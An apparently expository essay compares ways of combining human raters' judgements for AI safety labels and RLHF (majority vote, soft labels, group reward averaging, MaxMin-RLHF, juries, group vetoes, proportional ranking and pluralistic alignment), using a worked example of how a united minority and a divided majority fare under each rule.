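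A better test is to compare pairs of members across many replies. If members answer at random, almost every pair will agree on about half the contested replies. If there are factions, some pairs will nearly always agree and others rarely will. The next step is to check whether outsiders also say "unsafe" when a faction does. DICES-350 allows this test because all its raters judged the same conversations.

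In DICES, the multiracial raters had an index of 0.916, which was not statistically significant. White raters (0.908) and Asian raters (0.872) had lower values, so the index gives no special reason to think that the multiracial category hides factions. The evidence of factions is stronger for Asian women (0.540) and White women (0.752), whose values were significantly low before correction for multiple tests. The nine multiracial men had an index of 1.043 and the four multiracial women had 0.312, but four people are too few to divide into factions.

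There are still good reasons to expect subgroups in this category. It could include both someone with Black and White parents and someone whose family is Asian and Latine. The first may share many judgements with Black raters and the second with Asian raters, so each subgroup would have allies outside the category. Either might also recognise an insult that few others know. On replies about mixed families, all the raters in the category might agree with one another and with nobody else, making them a cohesive minority on the items that concern them most. Averages over 350 conversations could easily hide this.

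The important subgroups may not be demographic. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, a person's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem was the best single predictor of that person's ratings, just ahead of race, with average errors of 0.87 and 0.88 points. Neither improved predictions much on its own, since a model given only the text also had an error of 0.88. *When the Majority is Wrong* also warns that broad demographic questions can erase the experiences of smaller subgroups and the knowledge that different groups share from similar experiences.

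### When a cohesive minority always loses

Cohesion does not protect a minority from a united majority. Suppose 30 of 100 raters always vote the same way as each other, and so do the other 70. Over 100 replies on which the two groups disagree, none of the labels match the smaller group's vote, whereas the proportionality standard would give that group 30. If the 30 were instead split evenly on every reply, half of them would side with the majority each time, and the average member would agree with 50 of the 100 labels.

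The labels are the same in both cases because the 70 decide all of them, so the united group's members would not gain influence by disagreeing more among themselves. More members of the divided group match the labels only because more of them hold the majority's opinion.

The united minority still has the stronger complaint. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that people often think majority rule gives even the losers a reason to accept the result, particularly when there are many votes and the losers have other chances to be in the majority. The united minority has no such chances on the questions that divide the pool, while members of a divided group usually win at least some of the time. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) points out that under standard voting rules a majority may decide every question while some voters disagree with every outcome.

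The isolated factions are two cohesive minorities that share a demographic name. They have the same grounds for complaint as the united 30%. The group's low overall cohesion does not cause their problem, but anyone who looks only at agreement across the whole group will miss it.

### Estimating a fact or representing opinion

How much a group's agreement should count also depends on what the label is for. If raters are checking whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine, there is a right answer and the label is an estimate of it. A group that splits evenly gives little evidence either way, so it is reasonable for its votes to cancel. Agreement deserves more weight if members reached it independently and are usually right, but not if they all made the same mistake. Nobody is entitled to a share of the answers in such a task, so neither premise about proportional shares applies.

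A group can still object that a label is inaccurate if the vote discards what its members know. Coyne argues that when raters provide evidence about harm, a pool needs diversity more than proportional representation, because people in different situations can anticipate different harms. A few raters who recognise a coded insult may be enough, however small their group, if the final label takes account of what they noticed. Coyne calls it self-defeating to recruit people for the range of harms they can identify and then average their judgements away. In the example of the isolated factions, if the insult is harmful, the 90–10 vote gives the wrong label, regardless of whether anyone cares about group representation.

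Other labels are meant to represent opinion, such as whether a community finds a joke offensive. For these, Coyne recommends a pool that mirrors the population and a label that records the share of people behind each answer. An evenly divided group of 20 then adds ten people to each side, which accurately reflects its views, while a united group of 20 adds all its members to one side, so neither group gets more than its share. If the developer keeps only the winning answer, the label loses the divided group's opinions, but it also loses those of everyone else who lost. Low agreement is not a defect in such labels, and Coyne advises against using agreement scores to check their quality.

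A developer sometimes has to turn opinions into one decision, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. Coyne compares the raters in this role to a small legislature, whose authority comes from being a random and representative sample of the public. If a cohesive group wins decisions because other people are divided, that is an ordinary result of majority rule. Unlike a merely divided group, a persistent minority could reasonably ask for some protection. Coyne notes that some people think minority groups should have influence even when they are too few to qualify for representation by numbers alone.

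Developers often leave the purpose unclear, which can make a group look divided. Coyne cites the instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, which asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could answer with a personal opinion, a guess about what most people think or a guess about company policy, so two group members with identical views might give different labels. The combined safety label in DICES also mixes different kinds of judgment. A conversation is labeled "unsafe" if a rater answers "yes" to a question about misinformation, which is largely a matter of fact, or to one about unfair bias, which depends much more on people's values.

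## How proposed alternatives to majority vote treat divided groups

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to majority vote, usually to protect minorities. A rule that protects small groups can still favour cohesive ones, so we have to check separately how much a group gains under each rule when its members agree.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 raters, each rater chooses between A and B, which could be two labels for one reply or two replies to one question. Group C has 300 members, of whom 297 (99%) prefer A. Group D has 700 members, of whom 175 (25%) prefer A and 525 prefer B. A gets 472 votes, or 47%, so majority vote picks B.

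C supplies nearly one net vote per member and D only half a vote, but D is large enough to make up for its division. Even if all 300 members of C chose A, A would get only 475 votes. For C to win, at least 204 members of D (29%) would have to side with it.

### Recording the split or drawing one rater

A soft label records the share of raters behind each answer, here 47% for A and 53% for B. Agreement within C still affects these shares. If C had split 60–40 in favour of A, A's share would have been 35.5%. But each rater who switches answers moves the label by a tenth of a percentage point, whether or not the vote is close, and the label still reflects the 175 members of D who prefer A.

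A soft label of 47% doesn't show which raters make up that share, because a pool in which every group split 47–53 would produce the same label. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object that such labels show how many people disagree but not who disagrees or why. A developer also has to decide how to use the figure. A filter that blocks whatever most raters call unsafe brings back majority vote. Strong optimisation comes close to doing so. By the formula given earlier for trained chatbots, with equal starting odds and β = 0.1, a chatbot trained on these votes would choose A only about 25% of the time.

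Another option is to draw one rater at random and use that person's choice, which yields A 47% of the time. Each rater has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the label, no matter how the others vote. The average member of C gets her choice 47% of the time and the average member of D 51%, compared with 1% and 75% under majority vote.

The random draw has a drawback when most raters agree. If 90% of raters prefer one label, majority vote satisfies 90% of them, while the random draw satisfies 82% on average and picks the unpopular label one time in ten. This matters less in training data, where the effects of the draws average out over many items, than in a test set, where each label is treated as the correct answer.

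A maximal lottery uses chance less often. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a mix of replies that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head votes. If one reply beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so with C and D it always picks B. It mixes replies only when there is no single winner, for example when majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. When there are only two replies, a cohesive group therefore gets the same advantage as under majority vote.

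### Averaging rewards group by group

A developer can also fit a separate reward model to each group and combine them. *MPO* (2025) names two common ways to serve diverse preferences with several reward models: multi-objective RLHF, which sums the rewards using chosen weights, and MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the group with the lowest reward.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's reward advantage in C is ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60. In D it is ln(0.25/0.75), or −1.10. Weighting the groups by size gives:

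0.3 × 4.60 − 0.7 × 1.10 = +0.61

The combined reward is higher for A, although most raters prefer B. A single reward model fitted to all 1,000 votes would have scored B higher than A by 0.11.

The result changes because the logarithm gives more weight to near-unanimous support. A's advantage grows by 0.04 when a group's support for A rises from 50% to 51%, but by 0.70 when support rises from 98% to 99%. In this example, A wins if more than about 93% of C prefers it. The formula has no upper limit, so a unanimous group of any size would outweigh everyone else unless the developer capped the rewards or took similar precautions.

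The extra credit would make sense if 99% agreement meant that C's members cared more, but the figure only counts people, and all 297 who chose A might prefer it only slightly. In the Bradley–Terry model, a percentage reflects strength of preference when it describes one person's repeated choices, so someone who picks A 99 times out of 100 has a stronger preference than someone who picks it 75 times. D's figure is also ambiguous, since it could describe 700 people with a mild preference for B or two camps with strong and opposite preferences.

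Halpern and colleagues report that data with only one comparison per rater do not distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under mild conditions. If all 1,000 preferences were equally strong, adding them up person by person would favour B by 528 to 472. Averaging by group reverses that result because it treats the number of people who agree as a measure of how much they care.

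### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer worried about minorities might instead choose the answer that is best for whichever group fares worst. If we measure how a group fares by the share of its members who prefer the chosen answer, A satisfies 99% of C and 25% of D, while B satisfies 1% of C and 75% of D. The developer would choose A, because its lower share is 25% and B's is 1%.

Some members of a divided group are satisfied whichever answer wins, while almost every member of a united group can be left dissatisfied. With two groups and two answers, this rule picks A whenever the percentages who prefer A in each group add up to more than 100, and here they add up to 124. Group size doesn't affect the result, so C would still win if it made up 1% of the pool.

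Both group-based rules therefore help C more than majority vote does. Averaging the rewards exaggerates C's near-unanimity. Protecting the worst-off group removes D's advantage in numbers and gives priority to C because almost all of C's members would lose. That priority may be justified if B would do C serious harm, but the votes don't show whether it would.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known method of this kind in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They prove that a single reward model can fit a group less well when the group is smaller and more distinctive. In one experiment with movie reviews, a majority wanted positive text and did not care about length, while a minority wanted concise text and did not care about tone. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but did not satisfy the minority's preference for concision.

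Their method infers groups from raters' choices, so it does not need demographic groups. It alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each rater's choices and refitting the reward models. It then trains the chatbot to raise the lowest group score. If the method sorted our raters by this one choice, it would put the 175 dissenters from D with most of C. That would remove D's particular disadvantage, because the members of each new group would agree with one another. But the method would give a very small group the same protection as a large one.

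A chatbot can also mix its answers. If it gives A and B equally often, average approval is 50% in every group, which is better for the worst-off group than always giving A. When the two groups lean in opposite directions, the even mix is the best option under this rule, regardless of the groups' size or cohesion.

Using rewards instead of approval is also difficult because raters' comparisons show the gap between two rewards but not where zero lies on each group's scale. If we ignore the penalty for departing from the original model and score each group's less preferred answer as zero, the worst-off group does best when the chatbot gives A 19% of the time. If we score each group's preferred answer as zero instead, the figure becomes 81%. The raters' choices are the same in both cases, so where we set zero determines whether the rule favours C or D.

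### Predicting individual raters and seating juries

Some models predict how each rater would label an item. *Capturing perspectives of crowdsourced annotators in subjective learning tasks* presents such multi-annotator models as a response to combined labels overlooking minority opinions. These models keep D's two camps visible, and a developer could use them to check whether the same 175 people dissent on other items. But the developer still has to turn the predictions into a decision. If the developer counts the 1,000 predictions equally and takes the majority, B wins as before.

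In Gordon and colleagues' method, a developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system fills the seats with raters from the dataset who fit the description, predicts each juror's label, and takes the majority vote, or the average if the labels are scores. It repeats this with many different juries of the same makeup and reports the median verdict.

The verdict for C and D depends on how the seats are divided. On a jury of ten with seats in proportion to group size, C has three and D has seven. B wins 45% of these juries, A wins 24% and the rest tie, so B is the overall verdict if a coin toss breaks ties. With five seats each, A wins 74% of juries and B wins 1%. C usually supplies five votes for A, and one vote from D then gives A a majority. Equal seats were meant to put the groups on an equal footing, but they favor C, the united group, because each jury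 still decides by majority vote.

The system can also find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict. Here, moving one seat from D to C would be enough. A developer could then see that the outcome depends on a small choice about representation.

In one evaluation, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times the share implied by the original dataset, and the juries changed 14% of the classifications. The study shows that a jury's composition affects many labels, but it doesn't show whether the gains went to cohesive or divided groups.

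Predicted ratings can make a group look more united than it is. Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 comments with five ratings each from 17,280 people, an average of about 31 ratings per person. The model combines information about the comment, the rater and the rater's groups. On a scale from 0 to 4, it predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the combined label.

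Even so, the model may not be able to distinguish between D's members on a new comment, so its best estimate for each would be a 25% chance of voting for A. If the system turned each estimate into a vote, all 700 would vote for B, and D would wrongly appear to be a bloc. Averaging the estimates would preserve the 25%.

Juries may help the isolated factions described in the previous section more. Gordon and colleagues suggest changing the jury to suit the comment, for example by reserving four seats for women when an article concerns women's rights. A developer could also reserve seats for people of a certain religion when a reply mocks that religion. Either approach requires a dataset that records the relevant trait and includes enough people who have it.

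### One vote per group, or a veto for each

A simpler approach is to have each group vote internally and then cast one vote. C votes for A, D votes for B, and the result is a tie. This rule removes the reward for cohesion beyond a bare majority, because C's vote counts the same whether 51% or 99% of its members agree.

Giving each group one vote also discards minority votes within each group. D's vote is the same whether 175 of its members dissent or none do. The result can therefore depend on how the developer defines the groups. Suppose D is split into a group of 340, including all 175 members who prefer A, and a group of 360 who all prefer B. With no change in anyone's preference, the first group now votes for A by 175 to 165, and A wins by two groups to one.

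Oesterling and colleagues suggest taking the rules that underrepresented groups use to recognise unsafe replies and adding them to the model trained on majority labels. A reply would then be flagged if it matched a rule from any of these groups, giving each group something closer to a veto. They describe this as a way of modelling more perspectives, not as a replacement voting rule, and suggest that social choice theory could supply a fairer voting rule.

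If A means "unsafe", C's rules could flag the reply even though most raters call it safe. Each group's rules come from its own majority labels, so 151 objectors are enough in C, but 175 are not enough in D. The isolated factions couldn't trigger a flag either, because each contains only half of its demographic group. So this veto helps groups that are united in their objections much more than divided ones.

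Because the method can only add flags, false alarms are likely to accumulate. If ten groups each wrongly and independently flagged 5% of harmless replies, their combined rules would flag 40% of harmless replies. The figure would be lower if the groups tended to flag the same replies.

Small groups would raise more false alarms by chance. About a third of the ratings in DICES are "unsafe". If raters said "unsafe" at random at that rate, a group of nine would have an "unsafe" majority on 14% of replies, and a group of 25 on 4%. A developer who used such a veto would need to set a minimum group size or have flagged replies reviewed a second time.

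The table shows how much C's unity matters under each rule. Support for A is always 25% in D, and either 99% or 60% in C.

| Rule | C splits 99–1 | C splits 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | B | B |
| Soft label | 47.2% for A | 35.5% for A |
| Random rater | A 47.2% of the time | A 35.5% of the time |
| Group rewards averaged by size | A | B |
| Best answer for the worst-off group, by approval | A | B |
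| Jury with equal seats | A | B |
| Jury with proportional seats | B | B |
| One vote per group | Tie | Tie |
| "Unsafe" (A) if any group's majority says so | A | A |

Majority vote is unaffected here only because D's lead for B is too large for C to overturn. If 30% of D preferred A instead of 25%, C's unity would decide the majority vote as well.

### Guarantees for raters who rank the same replies first

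Theorists of proportional voting have tried to define what a minority should be guaranteed. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to compressing rankings. A developer can't train a separate reward model for each of millions of people, so it must reduce their rankings to a few representative ones. If 1,000 raters' rankings become five, each of the five stands for 200 raters.

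One standard they study is proportionality for solid coalitions, which the British philosopher Michael Dummett proposed for elections. A solid coalition is a group of voters who all rank the same options above every other option, though they may order those options differently. A coalition of at least 200 raters is entitled to one of the five final rankings, a coalition of 400 to two, and so on. Each ranking it receives must place the coalition's options on top.

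Suppose the raters rank eight replies. All 300 members of C put A first, so at least one of the five final rankings must also put A first. D's 700 members have seven different favourites, each with 100 supporters. If they all rank A last, they still form a solid coalition behind the other seven replies, so at least three of the final rankings must put all seven above A.

If every member of D instead ranks A second, but they share no common order for the other replies, D no longer has a shared set of top choices, and no favourite among its members has the 200 supporters it needs. The standard then guarantees nothing for D's favourites, even though D makes up 70% of the pool. C keeps its guarantee with 30%, and all five final rankings could put A first. Because the standard doesn't use demographic labels, it would protect a large enough faction inside D but not a scattered group.

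Two other standards cover more limited forms of agreement. Positional proportionality preserves how often raters place a reply near the top. In the last example, every rater places A first or second, so all five final rankings must do the same. Pairwise proportionality preserves head-to-head preferences. If all 700 members of D rank reply X above reply Y, at least three of the five final rankings must too, even if D's members agree on nothing else.

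Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove that positional proportionality can always be satisfied, and that proportionality for solid coalitions can too. The proof for solid coalitions treats each ranking as a path that adds one reply at a time. Each rater's path initially carries a fraction of a final ranking, and a theorem about network flows ensures that these fractions can be combined into whole rankings without breaking any proportionality guarantee.

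Pairwise proportionality would most help groups that agree only on particular comparisons, but it cannot always be achieved. The researchers prove that whenever there are at least two final rankings and at least two more raters than final rankings, some set of preferences makes it impossible. Such cases may be rare. The researchers' smallest example, with four raters and two final rankings, uses 24 options, and an exhaustive search found no failures with up to seven options.

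The problem also disappears if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be lined up so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Opinions about how cautious a chatbot should be might have this form, but opinions about which of several insults is worst probably wouldn't.

These results are not yet a training method. Many raters compare only a few pairs of replies instead of ranking them all, and developers would have to turn the final rankings into reward functions. They would also need a rule for combining those functions when the chatbot must give one answer.

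### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the wider effort to design AI systems that reflect or serve differing human values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms, which treat a divided group differently.

An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of choosing one. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. For C and D, the model would present both A and B, so its reply would include the views of both camps in D, and C would gain nothing from being more united than D.

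Small factions could still miss the threshold. Each isolated faction in the previous section has 10% of the population, so its answer would be excluded if the threshold were 15%. A low threshold risks false balance between well-supported and poorly supported views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each answer has, though they note that language models have trouble doing this.

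*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system that consulted several community-specific models and used another model to summarise their answers. The paper's method trains a single small model to give such answers directly.

A steerable model adopts a requested perspective, such as a philosophy, a value or a population's outlook. Steering works best for cohesive groups. Always answering A for C would be right for 99% of its members, but always answering B for D would be right for only 75%. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement may remain after a model is steered towards a population, and warn that broad categories can hide differences among the people they describe. Steering by a stated value instead of a demographic label would let D's two camps ask for different answers.

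A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the target population does. It would choose A 47% of the time, like the randomly drawn rater. This represents D's division accurately and suits simulations of public opinion. It is less suitable for a safety filter, which should give the same verdict on a reply every time. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a harmful opinion would appear in proportion to its popularity unless the designer excluded it.

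A model can match the whole population and still be wrong about every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% and 20% of people choose a given answer. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the population's 50%. Similarly, a model that predicted that 50% of C and 46% of D preferred A would get the correct total of 47.2% but almost entirely miss C's unity.

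Checking each group separately would expose the error, but small groups provide little data for such checks. These checks are especially lacking for models that present several views. Four of the works Wu and Bodhwani reviewed met their criteria for this form of pluralism, and all four measured it against an undivided population. None tested whether the models' answers covered the range of views within a country or demographic group.

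### The options raters see and the answers they may accept

All these rules depend on which replies raters compare, so a group can look divided just because neither reply was what its members wanted. For example, if both replies had been versions of B, C's members could not have united behind a version of A and might have split evenly.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* suggests that this is a common problem. It compares survey responses from 15,000 people in five countries with 21 language models' answers to the same everyday questions. People within each country varied widely in the values they preferred. The models' English answers nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When models produced four replies to a question in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply reflecting traditional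 values.

Asking one model to write four replies that represented diverse values raised that figure to 60%. This helped more than drawing replies from 21 models in the usual way. In tests with four training methods, models learned the underrepresented values much better from these more varied sets.

The researchers used the approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. More than 2,500 of its sets of replies each have judgments from at least ten people, so researchers can study disagreement about the same options. A developer could use those sets to measure cohesion when the choices include real alternatives.

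Another limitation is that in most comparisons, raters must choose one reply even if they would accept several. Suppose 210 of the 525 members of D who prefer B would also accept A. A would then be acceptable to at least 682 of the 1,000 raters, although only 472 rank it first. D's members would look divided over the best answer even though most of them would accept A.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for this pattern in Malaysia. Their introductory example is the date of independence, which could be 1957 for Malaya or 1963 for the formation of Malaysia. They had 20 participants judge AI replies to 107 prompts. For each prompt, three participants marked each of the same three replies as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more participants, so choosing a single winner discarded a reply that a majority accepted.

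The figure is weaker evidence of shared cultural perspectives than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-approved replies, almost exactly the share the study found.

Chua and colleagues report that the first-listed reply won 57 prompts, the second 36 and the third 14, although majorities accepted all three about equally often. If each reply were accepted at random at its actual rate, with ties going to the earlier reply, the wins would be about 58, 35 and 14. The gap may therefore come mostly from how the researchers broke ties. The study still shows that people often accept more than one answer, which a forced choice would hide.

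### The case for keeping majority vote

Majority vote has practical advantages over most of these alternatives. Anyone can check the result by counting. It requires no demographic data, no decision about which groups to recognize and no model of how strongly people feel. It produces the single label that a filter or test set needs, and with two options it satisfies as many raters as possible. In the example, 528 people get the label they chose.

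Majority vote can also be defended on principle. In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result (counting a tie as a result), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. Most of the alternatives give up at least one of these properties. Group averages, equal-seat juries and one vote per group make a vote's effect depend on the voter's group. A group veto treats "unsafe" differently from "safe", and a random draw leaves the result to chance.

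Giving up one of these properties can be reasonable. A developer may want to treat "unsafe" differently because missing a serious danger is worse than blocking a harmless reply. It could do so without using groups, for example by blocking any reply that at least 30% of raters call unsafe. This rule would count every objection equally, including those of D's 175 dissenters, but a small faction could still fall below the threshold.

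Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, doubt that any way of combining preferences is the right starting point. They argue that developers should aim for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow for differing values only within those limits. They point out that raters tend to reward answers that agree with them or sound confident, so even a perfectly representative vote could favour a false reply.

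This objection is strong for factual labels, whether the developer uses majority vote or a pluralistic alternative. But often several answers are accurate and honest, and a developer who needs only one must still decide how to count C and D.

A developer can use the majority label where a system needs one answer and still store each rater's vote, with demographic details if raters agree to share them. The stored votes would show that B won by 528 to 472, that almost all of C voted against it, and that a quarter of D agreed with C.
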